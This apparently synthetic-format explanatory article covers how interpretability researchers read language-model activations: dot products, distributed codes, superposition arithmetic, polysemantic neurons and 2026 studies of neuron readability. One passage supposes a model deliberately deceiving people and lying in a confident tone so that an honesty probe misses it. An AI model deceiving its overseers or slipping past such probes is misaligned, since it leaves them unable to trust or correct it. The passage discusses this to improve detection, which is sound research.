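# Reading meaning from whole-layer activation patterns in language models

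## What does it mean to read a whole layer as a pattern?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each piece of the text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such models work internally, call each number an activation and the whole list an activation vector. Reading a layer as a pattern means asking what the numbers in that list, taken together, reveal about the text or about what the model will do next, without first asking what any one number stands for.

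Safety is one reason to read a model's internal state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that developers and users keep discovering abilities in a model, some of them harmful, years after its training. Reading the internal state might reveal some of these abilities before they appear in the model's behaviour.

### One sentence through a transformer

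Llama 3.1 8B is a transformer, like most large language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave it a grammar test that included the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like". The next word should be "does", not "do", because the subject, "athlete", is singular, even though the nearer noun, "managers", is plural.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose each of the six words here is one token. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding, whose values it learned in training. This gives six vectors, one at each token position. The vector at "like" does not yet contain any information about athletes or managers.

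The six vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron. The attention block moves information between positions. In this sentence it could carry the fact that "athlete" is singular forward to the position of "like", where the model has to choose the verb. The MLP block works on each position separately, passing its vector through a wide row of hidden units. Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora and colleagues,

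r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output, m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MLP output, and r⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding. Information that one block adds therefore stays in the stream until some later block adds its negative.

The unembedding comes after the last layer and holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final vector at "like" with each of these, coordinate by coordinate, and sums the products to get a score, or logit, for each token. In a toy model with two coordinates, the final vector might be (2, 1), the vector for "does" (1, 0.5) and the vector for "do" (−0.5, 1). Then "does" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and "do" scores 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0. Finally, the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only these two words, "does" would get about 92%.

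The model's own output step is thus already a reading of a whole vector. No single coordinate of (2, 1) means "does".

### Directions, projections and cosines

The sum of products in the unembedding is a dot product, and almost every method for reading activation vectors relies on it. A direction is a vector of length 1 that a researcher holds fixed and measures other vectors against. The dot product of an activation vector with a direction is its projection, a single score for how far the vector extends that way. Dividing the projection by the vector's length gives the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), some small vectors come out like this:

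| Vector | Length | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −5 | −1 |

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so only the projection onto that direction distinguishes them. The vector (4, −3) is perpendicular to it, so its score is zero whatever its length.

Reading one coordinate is a special case of projecting onto a direction. Projecting (5, 0) onto the direction (1, 0) gives 5, the vector's first coordinate. People who study neurons and people who study patterns therefore disagree mainly about which directions deserve attention, those along the axes or others.

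Projections also stay the same under rotation. If we rotate the whole plane by 90 degrees, (5, 0) becomes (0, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6). Both sets of coordinates change, but the projection is still 3.

### Two vectors that share a name

"A layer's activations" can mean either of two vectors, and several later disputes turn on which one a researcher has in mind.

One of these vectors exists only inside the MLP block. The block multiplies the vector from the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and then applies a fixed function to each number separately. A simple example is a function that turns every negative number into zero. The results are the activations of the block's hidden units, or neurons. A second matrix shrinks the list back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the result to the stream. The other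 vector is the residual stream, which runs from the embedding to the unembedding and accumulates the output of every block on the way.

The coordinates of the hidden vector are special because the fixed function acts on them one at a time. For example, setting the negatives in (1, −1) to zero gives (1, 0), and a 90-degree turn then gives (0, 1). Turning first gives (1, 1), which has no negatives to remove. Because the order matters, rotating the hidden vector can change what the block computes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with them.

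The residual stream has no such step. If you rotated it, along with every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, the model would behave identically but have entirely different coordinates. On this argument, it makes little sense to look for neurons in the residual stream. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis.

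In practice, the stream's coordinates are slightly less arbitrary than the theory implies. The engineer Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. When they removed the small coordinate-by-coordinate effects of the model's normalisation step, the outliers remained. They then trained models with random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the outliers vanished from the stream. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each stored weight separately, though they did not consider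 this settled. If they are right, the special coordinates are a by-product of training that the model does not need.

Whether these coordinates mean anything is a further question, and de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, put it to a direct test in 12 models. They fed the same 627 sentences to pairs of models, matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of the other, and measured the correlation on sentences that they had held back. Then they rotated one model's vectors at random and repeated the matching. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. It fell in all 12 pairs, and it also fell when they matched coordinates to brain scans of people reading the sentences. Even so, the original axes did worse than the best rotation that the researchers could find. The effect looks real, but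 a drop of 0.02 is thin support for treating a coordinate of the stream as a unit of meaning. (De Varda and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", which is how the two vectors get mixed up.)

The choice of vector matters a lot for some purposes. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could maintain Llama's performance on the grammar test while they held all other units of the same kind at their average values. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they counted neurons in the hidden vector as when they counted coordinates of the MLP output, the vector that the block adds to the stream, even though one matrix multiplication separates the two. They hypothesize that this is because only the hidden vector has a privileged basis.

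Directions in the stream also don't simply repeat what earlier neurons have computed, although they could, since every MLP block adds to the stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers compared a random set of interpretable directions from the stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the neuron that best matched each one. They saw almost no resemblance in meaning.

### Local and distributed codes

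The idea that a pattern can carry a meaning that none of its parts carries is much older than transformers. Geoffrey Hinton set it out in a report, *Distributed Representations* (1984), and again in a textbook chapter of the same name with McClelland and Rumelhart (1986). They call a code local if each item has its own unit, and distributed if each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe this as a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons.

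Suppose a layer has three neurons, and input A produces the vector (1, 1, 0), input B produces (0, 1, 1) and input C produces (1, 0, 1). Each neuron is on for two of the three inputs. If neuron 1 is on, the input could be A or C, and if neuron 2 is on, it could be A or B. A neuron that is off does identify the input (neuron 3 is off only for A), but that is because this example has just three inputs. No neuron with two states can tell all three inputs apart by itself, but the whole vector can. Hinton and colleagues describe each active unit as standing for a set of items, and the pattern as picking out the item that is in all of those sets. Here neuron 1 gives {A, C} and neuron 2 gives {A, B}, and only A is in both.

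A dot product can do the same job. The dot product with (1, 1, −1) is 2 for A and 0 for both B and C. (Dividing (1, 1, −1) by √3 would give it length 1 without changing its direction.) This direction responds only to A, though no single neuron does. Someone who inspected the neurons one by one would find no clear meaning in any of the three and would miss this direction.

Now suppose two inputs arrive together. If neurons can only be on or off, A with B gives (1, 1, 1), and so does every other pair, so the pattern no longer shows which inputs are present. If activations add up instead, as they do in the residual stream, A with B gives (1, 2, 1) and B with C gives (1, 1, 2). Their scores on (1, 1, −1) are 2 and 0, so the direction still detects A.

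Hinton and colleagues also explained why a network might favour units that respond to many things. They imagined units that each respond to stimuli within a zone of a k-dimensional space, with the zones overlapping. With n units and zones of radius r, the accuracy of the combined code is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times more accurate, even though each unit on its own locates a stimulus less precisely. The gain depends on sparsity, because when many stimuli fall within the same zones at once, the pattern no longer separates one combination from another. The modern theory of superposition, which holds that models store more features than they have dimensions, also depends on sparsity.

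### Brains and word vectors

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether the brain represents information in single cells or in populations of cells, and De Varda and colleagues summarise both sides. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at one angle, and some in the human medial temporal lobe respond to one particular person, whether the cue is a picture or a written name. But in the frontal lobes of macaques, many neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once, and what they respond to changes with the context.

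Researchers on the population side developed ways to read many noisy units together. A population vector adds up the preferred directions of a group of cells, weighting each by how strongly the cell fires. If a cell that prefers "right" fires three times and a cell that prefers "up" fires four times, the sum is (3, 4), which points in a direction that neither cell prefers. Multi-voxel pattern analysis uses brain scans, which measure activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers train a classifier on the activity across many voxels to tell which kind of picture a person is viewing. Probing a language model's layer with a classifier is much the same, except that the researcher can record every activation exactly.

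The more direct ancestor is the word vector. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on vectors learned from text could solve analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In a toy version with one coordinate for royalty and one for gender, king = (1, 1), man = (0, 1) and woman = (0, −1), so the result is (1, −1), the position of "queen". Real word vectors have no coordinate for royalty, but the arithmetic still works because the difference between "man" and "woman" gives a gender direction, even if it doesn't line up with any one coordinate. Later researchers placed words on scales of size or danger by projecting the words' vectors onto similar directions. A word vector is the same in every sentence, whereas the activation vector at "like" depends on all the words before it, so it can hold facts about this particular athlete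 and these managers.

### Concepts, features and capabilities

People often use the words "concept", "feature" and "capability" loosely, and a claim about one can be mistaken for a claim about another. A concept is a property humans name, such as honesty or grammatical number. A feature is a property the model represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. A capability is something the model can do.

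"Feature" is the hardest of the three to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried three working definitions and did not commit to any. The one they had in mind while writing counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large model would have a neuron dedicated to it. Their hypothesis about how a model stores features is more exact. It says that each feature has a direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This hypothesis has a good deal of evidence behind it, but it does not imply that the directions match human concepts.

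In the athlete sentence, the capability is giving "does" a higher score than "do", which researchers can test by looking only at the output. The concept is singular versus plural, which a researcher takes from grammar. The feature might be that concept, or something narrower that isn't a standard grammatical category, such as "the next verb ends in -s". Either feature would separate "the athlete" from "the athletes" in the present tense. In the past tense, "liked" follows both, so only the singular-versus-plural feature would still separate them.

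## Why did researchers turn from single neurons to whole layers?

Reading a model would be easiest if each feature had its own neuron. A researcher could label the neurons in a layer one at a time and then work out how they affect each other. Researchers had some reason to hope for this, because some neurons in vision models detect curves or dog heads.

Researchers moved to whole layers partly because most neurons in language models were not readable. Some also argued that neurons would be the wrong thing to study even if every one were readable. Evidence against one of these arguments does not weaken the other.

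### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons respond to several different things, so their activation alone doesn't show which of those things is present. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one thing monosemantic. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in a vision model, Inception v1, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

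To find out how common the problem was, Bricken and colleagues scored a sample of neurons from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, along with directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in the same layer (a later section explains this tool). One of the authors rated them blind. For each neuron or direction, he tried to form a hypothesis about what it responded to. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well it fitted the tokens that activated the unit, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. The median direction scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

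One rater and one tiny model are limited evidence, but an automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each unit and judged whether the unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for the learned directions and 58% for the neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain all 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and kept the five that activated each neuron most, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron from these five excerpts, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Each description's score measured how well the predictions matched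 the real activations. The average score was only 0.15, as *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports, and scores fell in deeper layers. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7% of the total.

The true share of readable neurons could be higher or lower than 1.7%. Low scores partly reflect GPT-4's limits. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that stronger explainer models got higher scores. High scores can also be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons activate on all and only the text that their descriptions pick out, and whether they have the causal role that the descriptions imply. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

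One problem with studying a single neuron is that its strongest activating examples can mislead. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that fires on a huge variety of phrases, including "prime factors". But 16 of its top 20 examples, out of 10 billion tokens, were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those examples would call it a German neuron.

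### The arithmetic of superposition

Superposition is the leading explanation for this. A layer with d coordinates can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model used only those, it could read each feature without interference from the others, but it could store no more than d features. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with d.

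Random directions show how small the disturbance can be. If two random directions each have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis doesn't change the dot product, which then equals the first coordinate of the other direction. That direction's d squared coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. For d = 2,304, a realistic width for a small language model, this is 1/48, or about 0.02, so the two directions are typically within about a degree of a right angle.

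Now suppose 20 features are active at once, each with strength 1. The activation vector is the sum of their 20 directions. If we project it onto the direction of a feature that is absent, the score should be 0, but each active feature adds or subtracts about 0.02. Because the signs are random, these errors partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of their number:

√20 / √2,304 ≈ 4.47 / 48 ≈ 0.09.

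A feature that is present scores about 1, give or take a similar amount, so a cutoff of 0.5 separates present from absent very reliably. The cutoff becomes unreliable as more features are active at once. The table assumes the errors follow a bell curve and that the layer stores 100,000 other features, all absent.

| Features active at once | Typical interference | Absent features that score above 0.5 |
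|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | effectively 0 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 34 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 820 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 14,000 |

With 20 active features, about one vector in 250 contains a false alarm. With 100, false alarms outnumber the real features eight to one. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but only if few are active at once. That condition seems plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store facts about people who are not widely known and are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

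Bricken and colleagues found that real features cluster with related ones instead of being randomly placed, so they interfere with each other more than the table suggests. But a model can filter out small errors, for example with a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

The calculation assumes that a model represents two things together by adding their vectors. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, checked this in a vision model. The vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball came close to the vector for a picture of both. They call this additivity "superposition", following Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition. Elhage and colleagues use the word only when there are also more features than dimensions, which the elephant test can't show.

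Superposition would explain why single neurons seem to respond to a mix of things. If features lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, each neuron takes part in many features. Bricken and colleagues found a direction in their one-layer model that responds to Arabic script, and 27 neurons contribute noticeably to it. The neuron that tracks this direction best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture.

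### The toy models

Would a network learn such an arrangement by itself? Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Each input was a list of n features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

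h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the list of features, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. The columns of W are the features' directions, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The smallest case has two features, A and B, and a single number to store them in. Suppose the network stores A as a positive number and B as a negative one, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. The outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the network recovers the input exactly. It also recovers (0, 0.6). But if both features are present, as in (0.8, 0.6), then h = 0.2 and the network outputs (0.2, 0), so both values are wrong.

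Sharing a number between features A and B works well when both are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, they interfere only on the 0.25% of inputs where both are present. Reserving the number for A would lose B on 5% of inputs. If both features are always present, sharing fails every time, and the network does better to keep one and drop the other.

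The trained networks behaved this way at larger sizes too. With dense features, a network kept the m most important ones and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in superposition, and the switch was abrupt, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics. With five equally important features, two dimensions and each feature present 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. A linear version of the network, with no ReLU, never stored more features than it had dimensions. (In the example with A and B, nothing would have removed the −0.8.)

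Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks whose hidden units had activation functions, as neurons in real models do. Some of these networks contained both monosemantic neurons, which respond to one feature, and polysemantic neurons, which respond to several. The most important features tended to have neurons to themselves. The work showed that superposition can arise in ordinary training, and outside researchers, including some at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced parts of it. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in real models too, but were much less sure that features there would form pentagons, as they did in some toy networks.

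### Superposition in real models

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons from a layer, and tested which features the classifiers could detect.

Researchers tested the phrase "social security", which means something that neither word means separately. In an early layer, they found three neurons that respond to the phrase but mostly not to either word without the other. All three also respond to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Yet the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens that the researchers observed. Summing the activations is a small-scale version of reading an activation pattern, and it works because each neuron responds to a different set of unrelated phrases.

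They found neurons in the middle layers that seem to respond to only one feature. One fires on the word "return" only in code written in Go, and another fires on French. When they fixed a French neuron's activation at zero in the smallest model, the model's prediction error rose by 8% on French text and almost stayed the same on other text. In the largest model, the error on French text rose by only 0.2%. They stress that these neurons might still have rare triggers that nobody has noticed.

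Needing several neurons to detect a feature is also weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. A classifier for "athlete" might need several neurons because the model has a separate one for each sport, and each of those could respond only to its own sport.

The results across layers are also puzzling. Gurnee and colleagues saw signs of the most superposition in the first quarter of the layers, whereas Bills and colleagues got their worst scores in the later ones, possibly because a polysemantic neuron can score well if its strongest examples happen to look alike. The claim that neurons are unreadable seems too sweeping even on the evidence from 2023, and Arora and colleagues reopened the question in 2026, as the next section describes.

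### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one theory of what causes it. A neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons, though people often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing.

Even when a layer has enough dimensions for all its features, they might not line up with individual neurons. In the earlier three-neuron example of a distributed code, every neuron responds to two of the three inputs, but a change of axes would give each input its own coordinate. Under superposition, no change of axes can give every feature its own coordinate, because there are more features than coordinates.

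Training can also favour polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, and training lowers this loss. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain of the next token in A but divides its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. They also trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, and those neurons were still polysemantic. This persuaded them to give up on designing language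 models without polysemantic neurons.

Some computations need neurons that respond to more than one input. For example, a network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a neuron that helps compute (x + y)² will respond to both x and y.

Finally, the neuron may respond to one thing that the researcher has misnamed or that, as OpenAI suggests, people have no word for. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to pick out hockey players. When they averaged its activation for each token in the vocabulary, it looked more like a neuron for Canada. A researcher who expected hockey would have thought its other Canadian triggers were unrelated.

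A polysemantic neuron may still help someone interpret a model. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. The mix of concepts in a neuron may not be arbitrary, either. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that patterns of interference in two small models also predicted how larger models would behave.

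The choice between neurons and layers depends on which explanation is right. If a neuron has been misnamed, it only needs a better name. If features simply lie between the axes, researchers need to find better axes, and can then read the features cleanly from the whole vector. If features are in superposition, reading the whole vector is still better, but every projection will contain some interference, like the 0.09 above.

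### The argument about levels of explanation

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued for studying whole layers on grounds that do not depend on single neurons being hard to interpret. They borrowed the argument from neuroscience, where David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two views of cognition in 2021. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition comes from circuits of connected individual neurons. On the Hopfieldian view, it comes from representational spaces, which the brain implements as patterns of activity across populations of neurons.

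Both views can describe the sentence about the athlete and the managers. A Sherringtonian account would list the neurons and connections that carry "singular" forward from "athlete" and raise the score of "does". In a Hopfieldian account, singular subjects would put the activation vector in one region of the space and plural subjects would put it in another, and the verb would depend on the region. The Hopfieldian account could be true and useful even if nobody ever completed the list of neurons and connections.

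Zou and colleagues argued that research on language models was mostly Sherringtonian, meaning that it explained models through neurons and the connections between them. In their view, this approach had explained simple mechanisms but worked less well for complex ones. They cited the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in "More Is Different" (1972) that complex phenomena need explanations at their own level. Finding a circuit also took a lot of manual work. Zou and colleagues instead compared the vectors from contrasting inputs, and used this method to raise a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points without tracing any circuit.

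They went further and said that circuits probably can't fully explain neural networks even in principle. Their evidence was that some networks, including language models, keep working surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers. This evidence seems too weak to support the conclusion, because a network made of circuits could also survive the loss of a layer if other circuits did similar work.

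The main objection to Zou and colleagues' approach is that a high-level description may hide the mechanism. They acknowledge that they abstract away from lower-level mechanisms, which is fine for many purposes but risky for safety. Elhage and colleagues want to be able to rule out a model ever deliberately deceiving anyone, and they argue that this requires mechanistic accounts that hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the tests. For example, a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers on every test prompt might represent the model's own judgement of whether a statement is true, or it might represent a confident tone that the honest answers happened to share. The scores would differ only when the model lied in a confident tone.

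Labelling neurons does not avoid this problem. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. OpenAI also warned that even its high-scoring explanations describe a correlation and could fail badly on unfamiliar text. The objection therefore applies to any method that identifies only what a unit responds to, whether the unit is a neuron or a direction across the whole layer.

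## Are single neurons readable after all?

The low neuron scores of 2023 came from GPT-2 XL and a one-layer model, and the models that wrote the descriptions were weaker than today's. In 2026, several groups re-examined neurons with newer models and better tools. Arora and colleagues reported in January that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, and they used neurons directly to trace how a model reaches its answers.

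The debate grew much louder in October, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project that found readable descriptions for only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. He now believes that he and much of the field misread the evidence, and that researchers can understand most neurons as they are, without first training a second model to untangle them.

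### One main job

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them the neuron's poles. This makes sense for recent models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and an "up" value, after the gate passes through a function that brings most negative numbers close to zero. With a gate of 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. Both activations are strong, and they can occur on quite different text.

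In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

He also warns against relying on these percentages, because they depend on how many weak activations one counts. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it seems to have several related functions only if its weak activations are counted. The auditing tool also wrongly classed some of this neuron's activations as unrelated, because it checked only the preceding text and the word "boat" came just after them. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only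 strong activations.

The argument depends mostly on the word "arbitrary". If superposition explains why two things share a neuron, they may share it only because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere. Knowing one would then tell you almost nothing about the other. Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to new things during training that build on what it already responds to. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic, but its training history shows how the three are related.

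People can easily find a relation between two things once they know that both activate the same neuron. Watching neurons during training helps, because it shows the order in which the responses appeared. In a stricter test, people would predict what a neuron will start responding to next, or rate how related triggers are without knowing which ones share a neuron.

### InceptionV1 again

The best-known examples of polysemanticity came from the vision model InceptionV1, and Cammarata now interprets them differently. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is responding to a V shape that both have.

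Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the model was storing the car feature there in a form that later neurons could recover. But Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

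He also retrained the model with improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He blames the original result on architectural problems that made the late layers overflow, and on weak interpretability tools. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had a neuron for each kind. They did not mix more unrelated things, contrary to what superposition would predict.

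The retraining is the strongest part of the case for vision models, because it changes only the suspected cause. Its relevance to language models is less clear, because InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 named categories, which makes its last layer unusually likely to line up with things people have names for.

### Removing, describing and predicting neurons

Cammarata's figures come from an informal essay. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and set out three ways neurons could have turned out to be unreadable. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own. A neuron might respond strongly to such a wide range of text that no short description covers it. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

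Tigges and colleagues tested these possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP block consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from its extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

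To find out how many roles a neuron has, researchers traced which earlier neurons activated it on different inputs and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped inputs with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one dominant mode. For example, a neuron that mainly responded to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were truly polysemantic, with no dominant mode.

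A mode is a group of similar computations, so having one mode is not quite the same as having one meaning. Tigges and colleagues deliberately defined modes this way, and treated similarity between the texts that activate a neuron as a secondary question. A neuron could therefore respond to texts that look unrelated and still have one mode, if it performs similar computations in all of them.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues checked in three ways:

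- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo. If removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and the best possible substitute could undo 80, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 58.
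- A model wrote text from the description alone. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would do well on it even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's weather, so passages about Colorado's politics would be a better test. The 73% isn't directly comparable to the average score of 0.15 from 2023, because the two numbers measure different things and the newer one covers only strong activations. The writing test is more impressive, since a description that only summarised known examples would have no obvious way to beat all of them, though the neuron may also respond to things the description leaves out.

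A capable agent might also find a tidy description for almost anything. Tigges and colleagues included random directions among their baselines, which is the right comparison because if random directions had equally few modes, the results would reflect the method rather than the neurons. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons than MLP-output coordinates to maintain a model's performance, which gives some independent reason to expect neurons to differ from random directions.

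### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most earlier work studied what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead studies what the neuron then contributes to the model's output. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it also provides some outside check on Goodfire's claims.

Each neuron adds its output vector, w, times its activation to the residual stream. The activation changes from token to token, but w is fixed. Shone and Dunlap interpret w with a tool they call the J-lens, which identifies the words or concepts that an output vector promotes. The simplest tool of this type, the logit lens, takes the dot product of w with each token's vector in the unembedding. In a toy model, suppose w = (0.5, −1) and the vector for "John" is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1.5. An activation of 4 changes the score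 of "John" by 4 × (−1.5) = −6, and an activation of −4 changes it by +6. The same neuron can therefore promote or suppress "John", depending on the sign of its activation.

Shone and Dunlap found a real neuron of this sort in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes "John" on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its negative activations produce this effect, because they are the ones that occur when its gate is open. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

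A list of the neuron's triggers would make it look polysemantic, since password cracking and the Gospels have little in common, but its output is simple. The more useful view depends on the purpose. The neuron is a poor detector of text about password cracking, but it helps explain why the model answered "John".

Using this approach, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a much narrower claim than "99% of neurons have one meaning", because the percentage is of cases rather than neurons, and it concerns only what neurons add, not what makes them fire.

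They also addressed the objection that representations change from layer to layer, which would mean learning a new code for each layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This should also help people who read whole vectors, because a direction that one neuron adds in an early layer would not need a new interpretation at every later layer.

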